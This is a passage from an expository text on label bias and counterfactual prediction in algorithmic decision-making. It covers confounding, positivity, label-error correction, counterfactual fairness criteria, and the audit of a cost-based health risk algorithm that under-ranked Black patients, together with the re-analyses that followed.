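The two errors add up, so they can also cancel. Suppose the hospital's outcome is a dangerous complication instead of death, with the same percentages as in the table. Suppose also that intensive care staff monitor patients so nervously that they record a complication for 15% of those who had none. The recorded rates are then 19.3% for asthmatics and 10.8% for other patients, both close to the target. If the staff stopped making this mistake, the rates would fall to 6.5% and 9.4%, and the model would be much worse despite its better labels.

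### Reweighting by treatment

The hospital can correct the error in the first example without changing its labels. Suppose it has 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients. Standard care was given to 100 of the asthmatics, of whom 20 died, and to 900 of the other patients, of whom 90 died. The records of standard care already contain the right death rates, 20% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients.

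However, the standard-care records contain asthmatics and other patients in the wrong proportions. Of the 1,000 patients who received standard care, 110 (11%) died. If all 2,000 patients had received it, 300 (15%) would have died. Because the standard-care records include nine other patients for every asthmatic, a simple model fitted to them alone might also fit the asthmatics badly.

The remedy is to weight each standard-care patient by the share of all patients who received standard care, divided by the share who received it among patients with the same features. The weight is 50% / 10% = 5 for asthmatics and 50% / 90% = 5/9 for other patients. The 20 deaths among asthmatics then count as 100, and the 90 other deaths count as 50. The total is 150 deaths among a weighted total of 1,000 patients, which gives the correct rate of 15%.

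This repair needs two assumptions beyond the routine condition that each treatment is well defined and the records show what happened under the treatment each patient received.

The first assumption, which statisticians call ignorability, is that there are no hidden confounders. Among patients with the same recorded features, those who received standard care must be no healthier or sicker than those who did not. Suppose the doctors kept 100 asthmatics on the ordinary ward because they looked well, and nobody wrote that down. Their 20% death rate would underestimate the rate the other 900 would have had on that ward, and nothing in the records would show the error.

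The other assumption is positivity, or overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the doctors had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, computing the weight for asthmatics under standard care would require dividing by zero. A flexible model would still produce a prediction for them, but as *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) points out, it would be pure extrapolation, and decisions based on it could be arbitrarily wrong. Guerdan and colleagues think positivity is often a reasonable assumption, because institutions tend to use models for cases where staff have discretion and another procedure for cases where the decision is certain.

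The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. An analyst who worries about hidden confounders will want to record more features, but dividing the patients more finely makes it more likely that some kind of patient always received the same treatment.

Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, avoids the need for strict positivity by estimating the effect of a milder change in treatment. For example, the hospital could ask what would happen if every patient's odds of intensive care fell to a tenth of their current level. An asthmatic's chance of intensive care would drop from 90% to 47%. The death rate would be 12.9% for asthmatics and 9.9% for other patients, so even this change puts the groups in the right order. The method also works when doctors send every asthmatic to intensive care, but only because their chance of intensive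 care stays at 100% when the odds are cut, so the result doesn't show how asthmatics would do without it. Kim still assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

Sometimes the analyst has a rough measurement of the confounder, such as a nurse's quick rating of how ill each patient looked. Treating the rating as if it were the illness leaves some confounding in place, as *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains. An analyst who knows how error-prone the rating is can do better. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) shows how to estimate a treatment's effect from one noisy measurement whose errors follow a known pattern. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) derives conservative bounds on the effect for each kind of patient. The same-kind gap therefore depends on how well the confounder is measured, not the outcome.

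### Ranges in place of single numbers

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can report a range of estimates. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) calculate how wide that range must be when outcomes are visible for only some people. For example, a bank learns who defaults only among applicants who took out a loan.

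In the hospital example, the visible outcomes are those of patients who received standard care. Let μ be their death rate, and let u be the share of similar patients who went to intensive care. Let δ be how much higher than μ the death rate of those intensive-care patients would have been under standard care. The target is then

μ + uδ.

Assuming that there are no hidden confounders means setting δ to zero. An analyst who assumes nothing has to allow that anywhere from none to all of the intensive-care patients would have died under standard care. That puts the risk under standard care between 2% and 92% for asthmatics, and between 9% and 19% for other patients. The width of each range, 90 points and 10 points, is the share of that group who received intensive care. Because the ranges overlap, the records alone are not enough to determine which group is in more danger.

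Most analysts will assume something in between, for example that the unseen death rate is between half and double the observed rate. The ranges are then 11% to 38% for asthmatics and 9.5% to 11% for other patients, so they just touch. Asthmatics are certainly at greater risk for any factor smaller than two, but the order could be reversed for any larger factor. Doctors who know the hospital can say whether the two sets of asthmatics could have differed that much. This is more useful to debate than whether a hidden confounder exists, since one nearly always does.

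Rambachan and colleagues applied this reasoning to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If they ignored hidden confounding, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much hidden confounding would make this disparity disappear, so that others could judge whether that amount was plausible. When they built their own credit scores, changing the assumption about hidden confounding considerably changed which applicants the scores rated as risky.

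Random assignment can narrow a range without anyone guessing a factor. Suppose the hospital assigns patients to doctors at random, and one doctor sends only 30% of asthmatics to intensive care. Each doctor's asthmatics have the same underlying risk on average, so the 30-point-wide range for this doctor's patients holds for all asthmatics. Researchers have used the random assignment of judges to defendants in the same way.

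Another option is to use a second outcome that is visible for everyone as a stand-in for the true outcome, such as credit card defaults for people who never got a mortgage. This works if the stand-in agrees with the true outcome equally often whether or not the true outcome is visible. Rambachan and colleagues mention total medical spending as a stand-in for health, which seems risky when the decision itself changes how much a patient spends.

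Caution about hidden confounding can also make a treatment rule less effective. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) tested treatment-allocation rules that had to keep a certain risk below a limit. In simulated data with hidden confounding, the risk exceeded the limit under a rule that assumed no confounding. It stayed below the limit under a rule that allowed for confounding up to a factor of two, but fewer patients recovered.

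### Correcting both errors together

Guerdan and colleagues combine the weights with a correction for faulty labels. Their error model gives the label a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β for each treatment:

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

The rates can depend on treatment because treated patients are often under closer watch, and the team's re-analysis of data on a cost-based health program found a large difference of this kind. Anyone who knows α and β can turn the formula round:

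true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the patients with poor access to doctors in the billing example, this gives (14% − 10%) / 0.2 = 20%, which is correct.

The method makes this correction during training. A learning algorithm minimizes a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction, such as the squared error in least squares. Let L₁ be the penalty a prediction deserves if the true answer is yes, and L₀ the penalty if it is no. Ordinary training applies L₁ whenever the label is yes. Guerdan and colleagues replace it with a surrogate loss:

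- if the label is yes: ((1 − α)L₁ − βL₀) / (1 − α − β)
- if the label is no: ((1 − β)L₀ − αL₁) / (1 − α − β)

In the group with good access to doctors, α is 10% and β is 30%, so the penalty is 1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀ for a yes and (7/6)L₀ − (1/6)L₁ for a no. A patient in this group who falls ill has a 70% chance of a yes and a 30% chance of a no. The average penalty, weighted by those chances, is exactly L₁, the same as with a perfect label. For a patient who stays well, the average is exactly L₀.

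Their main theorem combines this surrogate loss with the weights from the hospital example. The weighted surrogate loss among people who received a given treatment equals, on average, the loss the model would have if everyone received that treatment and the labels were perfect. The theorem requires ignorability, positivity, the error model and known values of α and β.

Small errors in those rates can cause large errors in the estimated risk. The correction for patients with poor access divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the recorded risk becomes an error of five points in the estimate. If the program used 12% for α instead of 10%, it would estimate these patients' risk at 11% instead of 20%.

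To learn the rates, Guerdan and colleagues use what they call anchors, which are cases where somebody knows the true risk. There are two unknown rates, so they need two pieces of knowledge:

- Some people are at no risk, perhaps because a very reliable test has ruled out the disease. Any yes among them is false, so their recorded risk is α.
- Some people are certain to have the outcome, perhaps because of a biopsy. Their recorded risk is 1 − β.
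- The average true risk is known from other research, such as studies of undiagnosed heart attacks.

A second theorem shows that any two of these are enough. Suppose the program has two figures for the group with good access: 10% of patients confirmed as healthy still have high bills, and the average true risk is 10%. Its data show high bills for 16% of the whole group. Healthy patients account for 9 of those 16 percentage points, so ill patients account for the other 7. Since ill patients make up 10% of the group, 70% of them have high bills and β is 30%.

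An anchor cannot be checked against the records, because they don't contain the true outcome, and in the team's experiments the correction failed when an anchor was false. Each anchor must also hold under the treatment in question. For example, a published rate of undiagnosed heart attacks describes people under the care they were getting, and their rate under standard care may have been different.

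The rates can also come from a validation sample, a set of patients for whom someone has checked the true outcome. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) notes that the usual correction assumes a simple random sample, and that other kinds of sample require different estimators.

The error model is also limited by its assumption that everyone who receives the same treatment has the same α and β. If that were true, a proxy could never reverse the order of two patients under the same treatment, because the recorded risk would always rise with the true risk. The billing example reverses the order only because the false negative rates differ between groups. Correcting it with a single β of 50% gives 10% for the first group and 15% for the second, which is still the wrong order. Guerdan and colleagues accept that the assumption can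 be unreasonable, including for the cost-based health program, and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ between groups.

### Fairness on counterfactual outcomes

If a decision maker cares about the outcome without treatment, fairness tests should use it too. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) builds on earlier work by Amanda Coston and others to define counterfactual equalized odds. Like ordinary equalized odds, it compares error rates across groups, but it measures errors against the outcome without intervention instead of the recorded outcome. For example, among students who would fail without a tutor, a tool that flags students for tutoring must flag the same share of each group. It must also flag the same share of each group among students who would pass without one.

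Mishler and colleagues invent a school district to show the difference. Without tutors, 40% of a minority group and 20% of the majority would fail. In the past, the district gave tutors to 60% of the minority students who needed them and 40% of the majority students who did. Measured against recorded results, a new tool has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups.

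Suppose that 80% of the students who would fail without tutoring pass with it. On these assumptions, the tool flags 46% of the minority students who need a tutor and 58% of the majority students who need one. Past tutoring prevented more failures in the minority group, and the tool treats the resulting passes as evidence of low risk. If the district then gave tutors only to flagged students, minority students would be worse off than before, even though the tool passes the ordinary fairness test.

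Calibration can mislead in the same way. In the hospital example, a model that correctly gave asthmatics a 20% risk under standard care would seem to overestimate their risk, since only 6.5% of them died. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this problem and checks calibration against estimated outcomes without treatment instead.

Equalized odds can lead to worse decisions even when it is defined using counterfactual outcomes. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that wants both more graduates and a more diverse student body. They prove that, for almost every possible population, any admissions policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is worse than some other policy with the same number of places, which every decision maker with those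 two aims would prefer, however they weigh them.

An efficient policy sets a cutoff for each group and admits applicants above it. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate determines how the cutoffs relate to each other, and the number of places then determines how high they are. Admission rates must also be equal among applicants who would not graduate, but the same cutoffs would achieve this only by coincidence.

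The same result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so it gives no reason to return to recorded outcomes. The result also applies to decisions, whereas Mishler and colleagues constrain a score that a person then interprets, and they allow the error rates to differ slightly. The result is a good reason to use the criterion to find problems and to be wary of using it as a goal.

### Changing a decision and changing a person's race

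All the counterfactuals so far concern a decision, such as whether to assign a tutor. A different family of fairness criteria is based on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017.

A school can assign tutors by lottery to measure their effect, but it cannot assign race. Some critics conclude that race cannot be a cause in the statistical sense, a view summed up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports that Kusner and Judea Pearl, a founder of causal modelling, reply that people can reason about a change even if nobody can carry it out.

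Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the more fundamental objection that a designer must decide what race is before answering whether an imagined applicant, Nora, would have been admitted had she not been Latina. If race consists of inherited physical traits, one can imagine changing those and keeping everything else the same, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject that view as scientifically outdated. If there are no races, there is nothing to change. If history and power relations make race what it is, race has shaped most of Nora's life, so it is unclear who an otherwise identical, non-Latina Nora would be.

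Kusner and colleagues answer that researchers can change how others perceive a person's race. The standard example is an experiment that sends employers identical job applications under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded, because people also disagree about what the perception of race is. Such experiments seem meaningful whatever race turns out to be, but they show only how an employer reacts to a name, not what schooling or health the applicant would have had if they were of another race.

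Nilforoshan and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness can force a college to admit applicants by lottery. In their example, the college sees only applicants' race and test scores, and race affects scores through schooling. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance that similar applicants would have had in the other group. If the applicant with the highest chance could have had any score in the other group, the average covers everyone in that group, and it can equal the highest chance only if they all have that chance. Applying the rule in the other direction gives everyone in the first group the same chance too. The proof fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, but the researchers consider that unlikely in practice.

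Mishler and colleagues add that such criteria can be irrelevant. A child welfare worker has to act when a child is in danger, and should not base the decision on how much danger the child would be in if they had lived their whole life as a member of another race.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) applies these criteria both to decisions and to the benefits people get from those decisions. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows that two people with different causal models can disagree about whether a criterion holds, so a designer should at least say whose model a fairness claim relies on.

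Target specification bias does not depend on how this dispute ends, because Tal defines the target for skin cancer by imagining a change in what clinics do while keeping the patient's race the same.

### What a fairness test on a label can reveal

Analysts often don't have the true outcome, so they test fairness against the labels they have. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, ask when such a test is informative. They draw causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Where the true outcome causes the label, as illness causes medical bills, they call the label unbiased if people with the same true outcome are equally likely to get the label regardless of their group.

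If a model is unequally calibrated across groups on an unbiased label, it is also unequally calibrated on the true outcome. A model that passes the test on that label may still be unequally calibrated on the true outcome, because noise in the label can hide a real difference. If the label is biased, a model that is equally calibrated on it will be unequally calibrated on the true outcome, under some further assumptions that the team leaves for later work to specify.

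The billing example shows how this can mislead a developer who is trying to be fair. Suppose the groups are the same size and the model's features do not distinguish them, so everyone gets a score of 15%. The recorded rates are 14% and 16%, so the developer adds group membership as a feature. The model now gives 14% to the first group and 16% to the second, which makes it perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels. But the first group has twice the true risk of the second, and it now gets a lower score instead of an equal one. Mhasawade and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic health insurance data, where adding race removed the gap in medical spending at a given score but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

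Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs does not fully protect against biased labels, since other features may reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels harmed equalized odds more in datasets whose features revealed group membership. In two datasets where the features revealed little about it, even the most biased labels made no significant difference.

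Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased label to discover that another is biased, and someone who knows the field has to vouch for the unbiased one. For the same-kind gap, no such label is available. One could try to describe the hospital example as a labelling problem, with recorded death as a faulty label for death under standard care. Suppose intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so there are no false positives. Of the asthmatics who would have died under standard care, 67.5% survived, so the label's false negative rate is 67.5%. For other patients the rate is 6%. With these rates, Guerdan and colleagues' error model gives exactly the recorded death rates, 6.5% for asthmatics and 9.4% for other patients.

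The algebra is therefore the same as in the billing example, but the false negative rates are much harder to learn, because nobody can tell by examining the surviving asthmatics which of them would have died on an ordinary ward.

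## The audit of a health algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals already keep diagnoses and test results, so checking cost as a proxy for illness is much easier than finding out how an asthmatic patient in intensive care would have fared on an ordinary ward, which no hospital can look up. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* to produce what is still the main evidence on proxy bias. Their figures describe one company's product and one hospital's patients from 2013 to 2015.

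The audit examined a commercial algorithm that scores patients for high-risk care management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to try to prevent crises. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers used such tools on about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

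Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, as well as the patients' later health records. Outsiders who study a commercial algorithm can usually see only its results. The sample consisted of insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital, 6,079 of whom identified as Black and 43,539 as white.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The team checked the scores for calibration across groups, first against cost, which was the label, and then against health. The algorithm did well on cost, so an audit of cost alone would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

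Black patients, however, were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that other research associates with a 30% difference in death rates.

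Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients' average was slightly higher than white patients' (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). They also cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were considerably sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so a score that tracked illness would have shown a larger gap.

The team ran a simulation to show how this affected admission to the program. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% indicates the size of the disparity, not what a better algorithm would achieve.

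### Why an accurate cost prediction is biased on health

Black patients had annual medical costs $1,801 lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap narrows to $1,144 when patients have the same specific illnesses, so differences in illness account for roughly a third of it. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

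Obermeyer and colleagues list several causes that earlier research supports, though they did not measure them. Even insured patients may lack transport, child care or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor accepted noticeably more of the preventive care they were offered.

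The gap in spending, whatever its cause, leads to the bias on health by simple arithmetic. Suppose a white patient costs $1,800 a year for each chronic condition, and a Black patient with the same number of conditions costs $1,800 less in total.

1. A white patient with four conditions costs $7,200, and a Black patient with four conditions costs $5,400.
2. A model that predicts costs correctly therefore gives the white patient a higher score, although the two are equally ill.
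3. A Black patient reaches $7,200 only with five conditions.
4. Among patients with the same score, Black patients therefore have one more condition than white patients.

If each condition adds b dollars to a patient's cost, and Black patients cost g dollars less than equally ill White patients, then Black patients have g/b more conditions than White patients with the same predicted cost. Real costs vary much more than this, but the hospital's averages show the same pattern.

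The model could give the two patients with four conditions the same score only by getting at least one of their costs wrong. More data or a more powerful learning algorithm would reproduce the $1,800 difference more accurately. Leaving out race does not remove the difference either, because the inputs include past costs and procedures, and a patient who received little care last year will probably receive little next year.

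In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe this as a separate mechanism of algorithmic bias that is harder to detect than others. One reason is that developers normally look for bias by comparing predictions with the label, and here the predictions matched the label in both groups.

### Three models that differed only in their labels

There was some basis for choosing cost. Care management programs exist partly to save money, and sick people generally cost more. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that cost data are also widely available and need no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

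To compare possible labels, the team trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The models differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The team then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% of the remaining third of the data.

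| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. A developer who switched the label from total cost to chronic conditions would capture 4.4 percentage points less of the hospital's costs and 4.3 points more of its patients' chronic conditions. The switch would also nearly double the Black share of the top group, even though the other differences look small.

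A label measured in dollars can still be a large improvement. Avoidable cost, in the middle row, closes more than half of the difference between the other two labels. This makes sense because emergency care is one of the few categories in which Black patients generated more costs than equally ill white patients.

Because only the label changed, the experiment gives unusually clear evidence that the label determined which patients ranked highest. It does not show that 26.7% is the correct share. All three labels come from the hospital's records, and the experiment can't show which is closest to what the program needs to measure.

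### The doctors and the maker

Doctors had a say in who joined the program, so they might have corrected the algorithm's bias. The team checked this with the patients who enrolled, who made up 1.3% of the sample and were 19.2% Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

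The doctors corrected very little of the bias. The patients they enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, whereas the same number of people chosen only by predicted health would have had 7.6%. These simulations ignore practical obstacles, such as rules that exclude nursing home residents, so a real program would probably have achieved somewhat less.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

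The researchers and the company then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". In their view, developers need to know enough medicine to construct a better label, but they do not need new statistical techniques to remove such a bias.

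The replication shows that the original finding was not peculiar to one hospital. The 84% reduction in bias should be treated more cautiously, because it comes from a first experiment rather than a product in use and was measured by the number of recorded chronic conditions. A model trained partly on health should show a large improvement when tested on health. How much bias remains depends on how well those records capture illness.

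### What the new label leaves

A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor who recognizes and records it. The barriers that reduce spending on Black patients probably also leave some of their illnesses undiagnosed. If Black patients with five conditions typically have only four on file, a model that treats recorded conditions equally will still rank them below white patients whose five conditions are all recorded. The true difference in illness at a given score may therefore be larger than the one the team measured. Blood test results provide a partial check, but only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

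A better label could still correct for undiagnosed illness. The hospital could invite a random sample of patients for a full examination to find out how many conditions the records miss. The same-kind gap would remain, because even a perfect count of active conditions measures health under the care each person received.

For a care management program, the relevant comparison is between a patient's health with and without the program. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the original audit did not fully address this comparison, because enrollment could affect both a patient's costs and their health. They re-analyzed a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had published in place of the confidential records. Its artificial patient-years have nearly the same statistical properties as the real ones.

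They split both cost and the number of chronic conditions into high and low at the 55th percentile, the score at which the hospital referred patients to their doctors. A false positive is a patient with high costs but relatively few conditions, and a false negative is one with low costs but many conditions.

| | Not enrolled | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-years | 48,332 | 452 |
| False positive rate of the cost label | 0.37 | 0.64 |
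| False negative rate of the cost label | 0.39 | 0.13 |

High cost is therefore much weaker evidence of illness among enrolled patients than among others, and low cost is much stronger evidence of health. This may be because the program's nurses watch their patients closely and arrange more care for them, which raises costs at any level of illness. If so, a developer who used a single pair of error rates to correct the cost label for all patients would correct it wrongly for those enrolled.

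The way the hospital selected patients could produce the same figures even if the program had no effect. The hospital chose patients largely by their predicted costs, and people with high predicted costs tend to have high actual costs whether or not they enroll. This selection alone would raise the false positive rate and lower the false negative rate. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could explain the difference, because enrollment was not random.

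Obermeyer and colleagues had also checked for this problem in the original study, and ruled out a large effect of the program on the health measures they used. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the original study also found no sign that the program's effects differed by race, which would have distorted the comparison between Black and white patients. Only 1.3% of patients in the original sample and 0.9% in the synthetic data were enrolled. The error rates for patients outside the program are within one percentage point of those for all patients. The main finding therefore holds, and the re-analysis matters more for hospitals that might later correct or retrain such a model.

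Low enrollment also explains why relabelling works comparatively well here. About 99% of patients were not in the program, so their records already show what happened without it. A good health label is therefore close to the right target for a hospital that wants to predict who will be very ill under ordinary care. The match would be worse if the program grew to cover, say, a third of patients, because the label would then describe many people's health after they had received extra help.

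The checks do not cover differences in ordinary care, which affected everyone in the sample and remain after relabelling. The new label also does not show that the sickest patients benefit most from the program. Testing that assumption requires evidence on the program's effects.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

Within days of the audit's publication, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019). In the letter, which Government Technology quoted, the departments told the company to either show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it.

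UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost. This did not address the criticism, because the bias on health came from predicting cost accurately. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. UnitedHealth also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrollment figures weaken this defence for the hospital in the study, where doctors' decisions barely changed the racial mix. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, made the fairer point in Fierce Healthcare's article that other health systems might combine the score with more information than this hospital did.

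A test by another vendor shows that a cost label does not always have this effect. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) examined two models sold by the actuarial firm Milliman, which employed both Rode and Leida. Both models predict cost, but neither uses past costs as an input. Rode and Leida compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with an equal number of white patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 21.7.

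Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped to prevent bias. A simpler explanation, also consistent with their data, is that on average there was no shortfall in spending on Black patients for a cost model to reproduce. In the year the models were predicting, care for the Black patients cost about 7% more than care for the white patients, and the two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 against 9.3). A cost label understates a group's illness only where less is spent on that group than on others who are equally ill, and this evidently varies between populations.

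However, both the model's inputs and the count of conditions came from insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis misses unrecorded illnesses, and unlike Obermeyer and colleagues, they had no laboratory results to check severity. The test is reassuring about diagnosed illness in this population, but much less so about patients who rarely see a doctor.

More than four years after the original study, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). Obermeyer gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common this was. Obermeyer also extended the argument beyond race, to poorer, rural and less-educated patients and anyone else who gets less care than they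 need.

Obermeyer recommended that public health programs pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what they predict. Buyers could then test the predictions against that target on independent data, overall and within protected groups. They would not need to see inside the model, which makes the proposal easier for companies to accept. But they would need a record of the target, or something close to it.

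Researchers have since tried to make such checks more routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for comparing labels before training the final model. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and estimates how many records the network needs to learn each group. If that number differs greatly between the Black and white patients whom a label classes as high-risk, the label probably selects different kinds of patients in each group.

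They tried this on 1,024 records from a health care claims dataset. With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. With active chronic conditions as the label, they found no statistically significant difference. This agrees with the relabelling experiment, although a null result from such a small sample is weak evidence that the groups are alike. Two groups can look alike in the data and still differ in undiagnosed illness.

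*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The user names an impermissible outcome and one or more acceptable ones. The test adjusts the model's scores to each outcome and compares the resulting errors. A model passes only if its errors are significantly smaller for every acceptable outcome than for the impermissible one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test may lack the data to detect a real difference.

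Coston runs the test on admissions and criminal justice data, and also discusses a tool for diagnosing depression that should not merely detect anxiety or chronic pain. A health program could run the same test with high cost as the impermissible outcome and serious chronic illness as the acceptable one. If a cost model failed, its developers would at least have to explain why they believed it measured need.

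Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed of the recent re-audits in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*. They used the synthetic data from the 2019 study and converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. On average, the model predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, very close to the 1.36 observed.

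The score made large errors in opposite directions that the average doesn't show. The team sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories and found that the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions among those with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. It overestimated illness in all the healthier groups. The underestimated group contained 49% of Black patients' patient-years and 33% of white patients'. Within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. The racial gap therefore came partly from an error that affected all very ill patients and partly from a difference between Black and white patients with similar histories.

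Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label, one on chronic conditions and the other on cost. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the overall gap between Black and white patients was 0.13 conditions, which is much smaller than the commercial score's 0.65 but still statistically distinguishable from zero. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 relative to men's, because women in these data had fewer conditions than men with the same predicted cost. An audit of race alone would have missed this gap, which the model trained on chronic conditions did not show.

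These figures describe artificial records. Modenesi and colleagues warn that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in that outcome. They could expose the faults of the cost label because the dataset also recorded chronic conditions. Testing the chronic conditions label in the same way would require examining patients who seldom see a doctor.

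## Other studies that replaced or tested a label

When medical records miss an illness, researchers can sometimes learn about it by asking the patients.

### Pain in place of a radiologist's grade

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, but *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the grade misses some of the damage that causes pain. Grote and Keeling (2022) note in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that researchers developed the scale in the 1960s in a white British population.

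The team trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. The score came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as stretching the knee. A questionnaire can reasonably replace an expert's reading here because patients want their pain relieved, and only they can report it.

The data covered 4,172 people, about a fifth of them Black, with one observation for each knee at each visit. Black patients had severe pain in 58% of their observations, compared with 38% for patients overall. Black patients' scores differed from other patients' by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

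The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap disappears among patients whose knees look equally bad. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the 10.6-point gap, or about one point, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%, or about four and a half points. Some of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from the knee, although it is hard to tell which features of the X-ray the network uses.

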